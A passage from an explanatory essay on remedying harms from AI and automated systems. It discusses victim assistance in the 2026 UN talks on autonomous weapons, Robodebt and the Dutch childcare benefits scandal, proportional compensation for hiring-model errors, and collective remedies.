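Even the duty to investigate probably became weaker in the revised text that the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, introduced on 3 September 2026. In an automatic transcript of the session, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he said he had reduced one of the last paragraphs to its essence, "without dictating or interfering in internal matters". The paragraph's place in the text suggests that it contained this duty.

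The group adopted its final report the next night. According to Human Rights Watch (2026), Russia and the United States were among the states that weakened it, and the final version no longer refers to traceability or explainability. Without both, an investigator could not find out why the drone struck where it did. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the report created no new legal obligations and did not require anyone to share source code or training data. *Human Responsibility and Accountability* (Horan, Ellison and Spangenberg, 2026) found that the report also places few direct obligations on the companies that build the weapons. When In den Bosch summarised the agreed elements for diplomats the following week, he mentioned responsibility and accountability but not help for victims (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*).

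The CCW already has a model for such a duty. Its Protocol V, which governments adopted in 2003 to deal with explosive remnants of war (munitions left behind after fighting), has a clause on assisting victims much like the Mine Ban Treaty's. The experts had a mandate to take account of existing protocols, so a sentence on assistance would have been well within it.

### The decisions of autumn 2026

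The CCW's review conference met in Geneva in November 2026. Seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led the push for a binding protocol, and Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal was weakened on the last night. At about two in the morning, the draft would still have had states "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected both to the word "negotiate" and to the prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone.

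The expert group will therefore work on an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and governments will decide afterwards whether it should be binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the Swiss presidency called this a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. Neither account of the conference mentions assistance, and governments were still arguing about whether to have new rules.

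No state has a veto in the UN General Assembly, and support there is much wider. In November 2025 its disarmament committee voted 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions, for a resolution that called on the CCW to finish its elements with a view to future negotiations (Stop Killer Robots, *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, 2025). In October 2026 the committee's resolution received 163 votes (Stop Killer Robots, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*). These resolutions are not binding, but the Assembly can open treaty negotiations itself, as it did for the treaty banning nuclear weapons.

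States could also negotiate outside the UN, as they did on cluster munitions. In November 2006 a CCW review conference failed to agree to negotiate on those weapons, and Norway responded by starting the Oslo talks. Løvold thinks states serious about AI weapons will now have to look for another forum too. A treaty negotiated among supporters could include a strong article on victim assistance, although Russia and the United States would probably not join.

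Their absence would weaken an assistance article less than it would weaken a ban, because Salma's own country would owe her care.

### Why single out these victims?

Suppose an artillery shell hits Salma's neighbour Noor in the same week, and Noor also loses a leg. A treaty article that promised care only to Salma would be arbitrary, because the only difference between them is that software chose the target in Salma's case.

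Salma may not be able to prove that difference either. An autonomous weapon is any system that someone has set to work in this way, not a class of weapon like landmines, as Stop Killer Robots itself points out. A soldier could steer a drone onto its target in the morning and let another drone of the same model choose its own target in the afternoon, and the fragments would look the same.

A case from Libya shows how hard it is, even for investigators, to establish whether a weapon acted on its own. In 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that forces fighting there in 2020 had used Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones, which it described as programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. The manufacturer replied that an operator always decides whether to attack. The panel did not establish that a drone acting on its own had killed or injured anyone.

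The UN group's definition would make proof easier but is somewhat illogical. On the last day of the talks, in den Bosch explained that the definition depends on what a system can do, not on what its makers designed it for. An investigator might then only have to identify the model of drone. But someone hit by a drone under a soldier's control could also count as a victim of an autonomous weapon, because the drone was capable of choosing the target itself. A software update can also add that ability without changing any part an investigator might find in the debris.

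Supporters of an assistance article can answer the objection that it is arbitrary by offering care to all victims of the war, in keeping with the weapons treaties' rule against favouring some victims over others. In a political declaration on explosive weapons in towns and cities, endorsed in Dublin in November 2022, more than 80 states, including the United States, promised to assist victims and communities affected by armed conflict. The declaration is not binding, but a treaty could make its promise a duty. Salma and Noor could then get their artificial legs without anyone having to examine fragments first.

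Caring for everyone injured by weapons would cost far more than caring only for people injured by autonomous weapons. If autonomous weapons had injured 500 people in a country and other weapons 50,000, first-year care at $6,000 each would cost $3 million for the 500 and $303 million for everyone. A government might agree to the smaller sum and refuse the larger one. But to budget only for the 500, it would have to be prepared to provide a prosthetic leg to someone injured by an autonomous weapon and deny one to someone who lost a leg to another weapon.

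Covering everyone also leaves the article with little that is particular to autonomous weapons. Supporters can supply this by adding duties for the armies that use them:

- to log every launch, with the time, the place, the software version and the kind of target the weapon was looking for, and to keep the logs for years;
- to investigate whenever there is a credible report of harm to civilians, not only when someone suspects a violation;
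- to tell the victims, or their government, what the investigation found.

Only the user of a weapon can record how it was used and share that information. Protocol V contains a milder version of this duty. It asks armies to record which explosives they used and where, as far as practicable, and to share this after the fighting. For some autonomous weapons, the records would be incomplete. Armies want autonomy partly because jamming cuts the link between a drone and its operator, and a drone that explodes on impact destroys any data it could not send. The army would still know what it launched, when, and with which instructions.

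Armies would object that their logs reveal how their weapons recognise a target, which an enemy could exploit. Türkiye's statement suggests how strongly some governments would resist. An army could show the logs in confidence to an independent investigator and publish only the findings. The duties would still depend on honest record-keeping and would bind only states that joined the treaty. The injured can receive care without the user's cooperation, but without it Salma will probably never learn whether software chose the target.

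### Payments without a duty

Some militaries already pay civilians they have harmed, usually as a voluntary gesture and without accepting legal liability. The Dutch response to an air strike on the Iraqi town of Hawija shows how this can work in practice, although the strike did not involve an autonomous weapon. On the night of 2 June 2015, Dutch F-16 pilots bombed an Islamic State car bomb factory that planners had chosen as a target in advance. The explosives inside blew up and flattened much of the surrounding area. At least 70 civilians died. The peace organisation PAX and researchers who interviewed more than a hundred survivors and relatives later put the number at 85 or more.

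That month the Dutch defence minister told parliament that she knew of no civilian casualties from Dutch strikes, although American officers had already warned her ministry that there probably were some. The government acknowledged its role only in November 2019, after the broadcaster NOS and the newspaper NRC revealed it. In 2020 it set aside about €4.4 million for UN agencies to carry out rebuilding projects in Hawija, such as improving the electricity supply. It decided against paying individuals, so a widow would receive nothing from it to replace her husband's income. Survivors and relatives sued the Dutch state, which maintained that the strike had been lawful.

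Basim Razzo, a victim of another Dutch strike that year, fared differently. In September 2015 a Dutch aircraft bombed his and his brother's homes in Mosul after intelligence officers mistook the houses for an Islamic State headquarters. The attack killed Razzo's wife, daughter, brother and nephew. He turned down $15,000 from the American military. In 2020 the Netherlands paid him compensation, which it also described as voluntary. Razzo spoke fluent English and *The New York Times* had investigated his case at length, while few people in Hawija had either advantage.

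Civilians can go unpaid even when there is money to pay them. The US Congress made $3 million available for payments to civilians in 2020, and the Pentagon paid out none of it that year.

Under a duty like the one in the cluster munition treaty, Iraq would have immediately owed medical care to the people injured in the 2015 Dutch air strike on Hawija, though its hospitals could hardly have provided it while Islamic State held the town. The Netherlands would have owed them no more than any other donor. A duty to record and investigate would have done more to counter the Dutch government's silence. In 2025, the defence ministry found footage of the aftermath that it had earlier said no longer existed.

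## Repairing algorithmic harms spread over many people

Salma can see what the drone did to her, but when a scoring or selection system does harm, many thousands of people may each lose a few hundred dollars or a chance at a job, and most of them could never prove it. Australia and the Netherlands have spent billions repairing harm on that scale, but the response to most AI incidents is much smaller.

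### What usually follows an incident

Xiao and colleagues, who found compensation mentioned in only 6% of the AIAAIC repository's incidents, also studied other responses. They first picked out 671 incidents that had led to something more tangible than a statement, such as a refund, a redesign or a serious investigation. From a random 200 of these, they identified ten kinds of response, which they grouped under four goals. They then counted each kind across all 1,060 incidents.

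| Goal | What it covers | Share of incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement | Public protest, statements by those responsible | 54% |
| Attribution | Investigations, lawsuits | 47% |
| Remedy | Penalties, compensation, product recalls, removal of content | 25% |
| Reform | Design changes, shutting a product down, new laws or policies | 20% |

These figures overstate the response. Denials count as acknowledgement, including Tesla's release of vehicle logs to suggest that a driver had caused a crash. Remedy includes fines paid to the state and the removal of harmful content, neither of which gives victims any money.

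Among the 65 incidents with any mention of compensation, the sums vary widely. A Milan court ordered Google to pay an entrepreneur €3,800 for autocomplete suggestions that damaged his reputation. A background-check company and its subsidiary provided $10.5 million in relief over inaccurate reports. Affected people often protested or sued, but Xiao and colleagues found that they were largely absent from decisions on compensation, redesign and policy.

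### Robodebt

Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government ran an automated system, later nicknamed Robodebt, to recover social security payments it thought it had overpaid. Recipients reported their earnings every fortnight, and their benefits depended on what they earned in that fortnight. Robodebt took the tax office's earnings totals for longer periods, spread them evenly over the fortnights, and compared the results with what people had reported.

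Suppose Leah earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half a year, or A$13,000 in all. She then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no income. Averaging spreads her A$13,000 over the year's 26 fortnights, so she appears to have hidden A$500 of income in every fortnight she was on benefits. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar of income above A$100 a fortnight, the system calculates that the government overpaid her by A$200 a fortnight, or A$2,600 in total.

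Leah owed nothing, but she had to explain the discrepancy. If she could not, perhaps because an old employer had closed and she had lost her payslips, the department recorded a debt, which it could then take from her later benefits, tax refund or bank account. According to the Federal Court of Australia's summary of *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

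Robodebt is a useful precedent, although it did not learn from data or make predictions, as AI usually does. Automation let a department accuse people much faster than its staff could check the accusations, and the accused had to find the errors themselves. An AI system that scored claimants could do the same, and its mistakes would be harder to explain than errors from averaging income.

Katherine Prygodicz and others began a class action in November 2019. The government admitted that it had no proper legal basis for debts that rested only on averaging, and promised to cancel them and refund what it had collected. In 2020 it agreed to pay a further A$112 million, including legal costs, and the court approved the settlement in June 2021. About 394,000 people were due a share, worth about A$260 on average. This roughly made up for the interest they had lost, and left little to compensate for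 months of fear about a debt they did not owe. People who had received a false debt but never paid any of it got no money.

In 2021, the judge thought officials should have known that averaging was unreliable, but saw little evidence that they knew the scheme was unlawful. A royal commission, a public inquiry with power to demand documents, then published thousands of papers, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. The government's own lawyers had questioned averaging in 2014, before the scheme began, which supported the much more serious claim that officials had known they were acting unlawfully or had not cared.

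Two recipients asked to reopen the case in September 2024, and in 2025 the government agreed to a new settlement of up to A$548.5 million. Of this, A$475 million is for compensation and the rest is for legal and administrative costs. Rowland, who announced the settlement as attorney-general in *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*, called the scheme "illegal and immoral", but the government still did not admit liability. The inquiry compensated nobody, but its evidence helped to win about four times as much compensation as the 2020 settlement had provided.

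Justice Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, approved the new settlement on 23 June 2026. Claimants can choose between a quick fixed payment and an individual assessment:

- Someone from whom the government collected an unlawful debt can have A$1,750 without giving any evidence of loss.
- Someone who never paid, or who turned out to owe at least as much as they had paid, can have A$1,000 after showing that the false debt caused some other loss.
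- Anyone in either position can ask for an individual assessment instead. This can bring up to A$20,000 for distress that followed from a financial loss and up to A$50,000 for a psychiatric illness, as well as other losses.

The settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt materially contributed to that death. These claimants must have an individual assessment. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) requires claimants to show only that the debt "materially contributed" to the harm, so a history of depression does not defeat a claim.

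According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, fixed payments should arrive between October 2026 and March 2027, and individual payments should begin in mid-2028. Someone who received a false demand in 2016 and developed a psychiatric illness will therefore have waited about twelve years. In September 2026 the government promised a law to exempt the payments from tax and income tests, as AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reports. Without such a law, the compensation could reduce victims' current benefits.

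The lawsuits were also expensive. Omni Bridgeway, which financed the second round, asked for A$71.25 million of the compensation. Beach allowed A$35 million, about six times what Omni Bridgeway had spent, and the company has appealed, according to *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* (Caulfield, 2026). If the ruling stands, lawyers, administrators and the funder could receive up to A$108.5 million, a fifth of the settlement. SBS News (2026), reporting on the court's approval, puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, well above the A$1.7 billion it had expected the wider package to save.

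### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents receive childcare benefit in advance and pay part of the cost themselves. For years the tax office demanded the whole benefit back when it found a small mistake. A parent who had received €10,000 and could not prove she had paid the last €200 of her own share might have to repay it all. The country's highest administrative court accepted this reading of the law until October 2019. Officials also labelled many parents fraudsters and refused them affordable repayment plans. Families lost homes and jobs, and the authorities took some of their children into care. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

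From 2013 the Dutch tax office used an AI model trained on past cases to give each application a risk score. Officials examined the applications with the highest scores, generally without knowing why they had scored so high. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that the system had unlawfully used whether applicants were Dutch nationals as a risk indicator.

The model selected parents for checks, but officials set the debts under the all-or-nothing rule. Some parents came under suspicion because investigators were looking into their childcare agency. A fairer model would have spread the checks more evenly between Dutch and foreign parents, but any parent it selected could still have lost €10,000 over €200.

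In December 2020 the government promised €30,000 to every parent it recognised as a victim. Officials would pay after a light check and work out the actual loss later. The government also cancelled debts to public bodies, paid off many private debts and later gave the children between €2,000 and €10,000 each. Municipalities offered help with housing, health, work, money and family life. This support comes close to the assistance that the weapons treaties describe, but it is open only to people affected by one scandal.

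If 200 officials have 60,000 applications and a full assessment takes one official a week, the last family waits 300 weeks, nearly six years. With a light check that takes half a day, the last family waits 30 weeks, so a light check was much better for parents facing eviction.

It was also less accurate. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) reports on an investigation by the newspaper NRC, whose sources said that the ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims. At €30,000 or more each, they would have received at least €600 million, which the ministry will not ask them to repay. Senior officials and politicians had ignored repeated internal warnings, which delayed help for real victims.

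The delay probably arose because recognition entitled a parent to a full assessment and a chance to claim further damages as well as the €30,000, so every mistaken recognition lengthened the queue. The government could have paid a quick sum to get families through the crisis and checked more closely before admitting anyone to the slower procedures. The size of the quick payment also matters. A payment the size of Australia's A$1,750 would cost A$35 million if 20,000 people received it by mistake, but it would not have saved many families from eviction.

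Nearly six years after the promise, much of the repair is unfinished. Officials had finished nearly all the full assessments, according to the government's progress report for the first half of 2026 (1848.nl, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen*, 2026). Claims for further damages now go through MijnHerstel, a government channel, or SGH, a foundation that Princess Laurentien set up. In parliamentary questions titled *De opnieuw opgelopen vertraging bij de hersteloperatie toeslagen*, Moinat (2026) cited a newspaper report that parents were waiting 180 days for SGH even to take up their claim.

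SGH was settling about 300 claims a month in September 2026, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026). The responsible minister, Sandra Palmen, wants at least 675 a month so that everyone entitled to extra compensation has an offer by the end of 2027. SGH would settle about 4,500 claims by then at 300 a month, compared with roughly 10,100 at 675. Palmen has set up a task force to speed up settlements.

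The rules for municipal help are also still changing. *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken* (Enneking, 2026) describes a bill from October that would set the steps, deadlines and support available, and give parents living abroad the same terms as parents in the Netherlands.

The children have fared worst. The government promised to review the files of all the children taken into care, but EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) reported in September that it would not do so for now. On 25 November a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to the children of one affected parent, and van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti raised the ruling in parliament on 3 December (*Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, 2026). If other courts agree, many children could claim more than the fixed sums.

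### What official records made possible

Both governments could find their victims because they had sent them letters, demanded money from them and kept files. No AI incident database can provide comparable records. Dutch parents had to apply, but they knew that the tax office had pursued them, and the office could look up how much it had reclaimed.

Australia went further in its first settlement. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, Justice Murphy (2021) approved payments to eligible people whose current bank details the government held, without requiring anyone to register. The 2025 settlement required registration, and only about 34% of the class responded to notices the government sent by post, email, text message and its online portal. One objector had warned that people on low incomes, paid automatically last time, would not realise they now had to act. Beach considered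 registration reasonable because the new scheme was more complex, but he accepted that some victims may not have registered because they struggle with bureaucracy.

For the A$1,750 payment, at least, the government already knew whom it had taken money from. But paying that sum to all 381,000 of them would have cost about A$667 million, more than the A$475 million available. Dividing the fund equally among them would have given each about A$1,250 and left nothing for a bereaved mother or someone with a psychiatric illness. Registration made larger payments possible by leaving out most of those entitled. Any money left over goes back to the government, although Beach expected claims to use up most of it.

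These cases were unusually easy to repair in another respect. An old payslip could show what Leah had earned in a given fortnight, so the wrong figure could be checked against the right one. The state that caused the harm also kept the evidence and could pay compensation from taxes. People rejected by a private employer's software may have none of these advantages.

### When nobody can prove a loss

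Suppose 100,000 people apply for jobs through a recruitment company, which would normally reject 40,000 of them. It installs a faulty AI model, and rejections rise to 44,000. The model has wrongly rejected 4,000 people, but nobody can tell which ones. Each of the 44,000 has a 1 in 11 chance of having been wronged.

A court that asks whether the model more likely than not caused each person's loss must dismiss all 44,000 claims. If 4,000 of the rejections were wrongful and each cost $11,000 in lost wages, the company has caused $44 million in damage and pays nothing. The EU's product liability rules would not help, because they exclude purely economic loss.

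Under a proportional rule, each person receives their loss multiplied by the chance that the model caused it. With a loss of $11,000 and a one-in-eleven chance, each of the 44,000 people receives $1,000. The payments total $44 million, which equals the loss the model caused. The company therefore has the same financial reason to test its model as it would if every victim could prove a case.

The rule works much better as a deterrent than as compensation. Nobody can identify the 4,000 people whom the model wronged. They lose $11,000 each and get back $1,000. The other 40,000 also get $1,000 each, although the model caused them no loss. Only $4 million of the $44 million reaches the people it is meant for.

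With better evidence, more of the compensation reaches the people who were wronged. Suppose the company's logs show that all 4,000 wrongful rejections were among 11,000 applicants who scored just below the cut-off. Each of them then has a 4 in 11 chance of having been wronged and would receive that share of the $11,000 loss, or $4,000. Of the $44 million paid, $16 million would reach the right people. Under the ordinary more-likely-than-not test, compensation is too low when the chance is below 50% and too high when it is above. If the logs narrowed the group to 7,000, each would have a 57% chance and could claim the full $11,000 under that test, and the company would pay $77 million for $44 million of damage.

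Courts have occasionally divided losses in this way. In 1989 an American appeals court considered the case of eight firefighters in Washington, DC, who had lost out on two promotions because of race. Nobody could know which two would have been chosen, so the court held that the eight should share the value of two promotions. That was easier than the hiring case because everyone agreed on the number of lost promotions.

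With a hiring model, the number of people the company would have rejected anyway is open to dispute. The company will say it had fewer vacancies or weaker applicants that year and would have rejected 43,000 people without the model, which would cut the payment to $250. If it would have rejected only 39,000, the payment should be $1,250. An auditor could get a better estimate by running the old selection method and the new model on the same applications, if someone kept them. An industry fund could use the same formula without a lawsuit, but it would need the same estimate.

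Many people also find it wrong to pay 40,000 applicants who lost nothing because of the model. The rule is easier to defend if the wrong is being put through a faulty process, as all 100,000 applicants were. But then those who got jobs have the same complaint, and a figure based on lost wages is hard to justify. It seems more honest to accept that the payment is a rough way of making the company bear the cost, and to ask whether individual payments are the best use of the money.

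### When collective measures fit better

The low response to claims notices is one reason to doubt it. If only 9% of the 44,000 applicants sent in a form, as is typical in American consumer cases, the company would pay out just under $4 million. A court could divide the whole $44 million among those who claimed, giving them about $11,100 each, though ten out of eleven would have lost nothing. It could return the unclaimed money to the company, as the Robodebt settlement returns any surplus to the government, but this would remove most of the deterrent. Or it could spend the unclaimed money on something that benefits the whole group.

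Correcting the decisions should usually come before money or projects. When the Australian government cancelled the Robodebts, it erased about A$1 billion in false debts that it had not yet collected and refunded the A$751 million that it had. This was worth far more than all the compensation, and the 433,000 people affected did not have to prove anything about their lives. A bank could similarly reconsider every application that a faulty model had scored. An employer could do less, because it has already filled most of the jobs, but it could reconsider rejected applicants when new jobs open.

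Community funds suit losses that are too small to pay out one by one. If a faulty pricing system overcharged 10 million households by $2 each and each payment cost $3 to send, returning the $20 million would cost $30 million. A supermarket with customer accounts could credit them directly, but if nobody has a list of the affected households, the money would do more good in a fund for free consumer advice. The hiring company's $44 million could pay for training and job advice where most of its applicants live.

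Such a fund can easily miss the people who were harmed most. The Dutch government's projects in Hawija gave a widow no income, and a wrongly rejected applicant who has since moved away gains nothing from a training centre. The company may also prefer projects that carry its name. Members of the affected group should therefore help choose how to spend the money, and anyone with a serious loss that they can prove, such as a Robodebt victim with a psychiatric illness, should keep an individual claim.

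Colombia's Law 1448 provides for collective as well as individual reparation, so a village that was harmed together can agree on a programme for the whole community. Collective reparation suits neighbourhoods like those where the Dutch government ran SyRI, its system for detecting benefit fraud, because suspicion fell on everyone who lived there. It suits the 44,000 applicants less well because they have never met and many do not know that they belong to a group.

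Changing the system benefits people who have not yet been harmed. If the recruitment company keeps using its model, it will wrongly reject another 4,000 people next year, at a cost of another $44 million. Withdrawing the model is probably worth more than any payment for past rejections and requires no list of victims, but it does nothing for people the company has already rejected.

Xiao and colleagues found design changes in 112 of their 1,060 incidents. Companies initiated nearly all of these changes, typically without outside oversight. LinkedIn, for example, used more diverse names to reduce gender bias in an algorithm. Some of these changes may have worked well, but the public has to rely on the companies' own accounts. A regulator could require the recruitment company to have an independent auditor test the new model on old applications and publish the number of wrongful rejections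 before and after.

### Harms that no payment reaches

Money also cannot fully repair some losses that are easy to identify. A child who spent six years in foster care because of a wrong benefit decision can be compensated but cannot get those years back. Beach wrote that no monetary compensation could ever be adequate for the suffering that Robodebt caused. Payments to bereaved parents are still worth making, since they can help cover funerals and therapy and can show that the state takes the death seriously.

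Damage to public debate is different, because there is no individual loss to measure. Suppose that AI-generated videos of a candidate taking bribes reach 5 million voters a week before an election. Some change their vote, others stay at home, and many stop believing real videos. People who never saw the fakes still live under the resulting government. Paying $10 to each voter who saw them would cost $50 million and would not restore the lost votes or trust.

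Any measures that might help are collective. Platforms could show a correction to everyone who saw the videos, investigators could publish who paid for them, and legislators could require political advertisers to keep public records. But corrections arrive late, and many people will not believe them. Prevention therefore matters more here than for a mistaken benefit debt, which a government can still cancel years later.

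In principle, a court can even reverse the public's decision. In December 2024 Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election after the intelligence services described a coordinated TikTok campaign that had promoted one candidate. Romanians voted again in May 2025. This was a kind of restitution for the whole electorate, but it also cancelled the votes of millions of people who had not been deceived, and many Romanians thought the annulment harmed democracy more than the campaign had.
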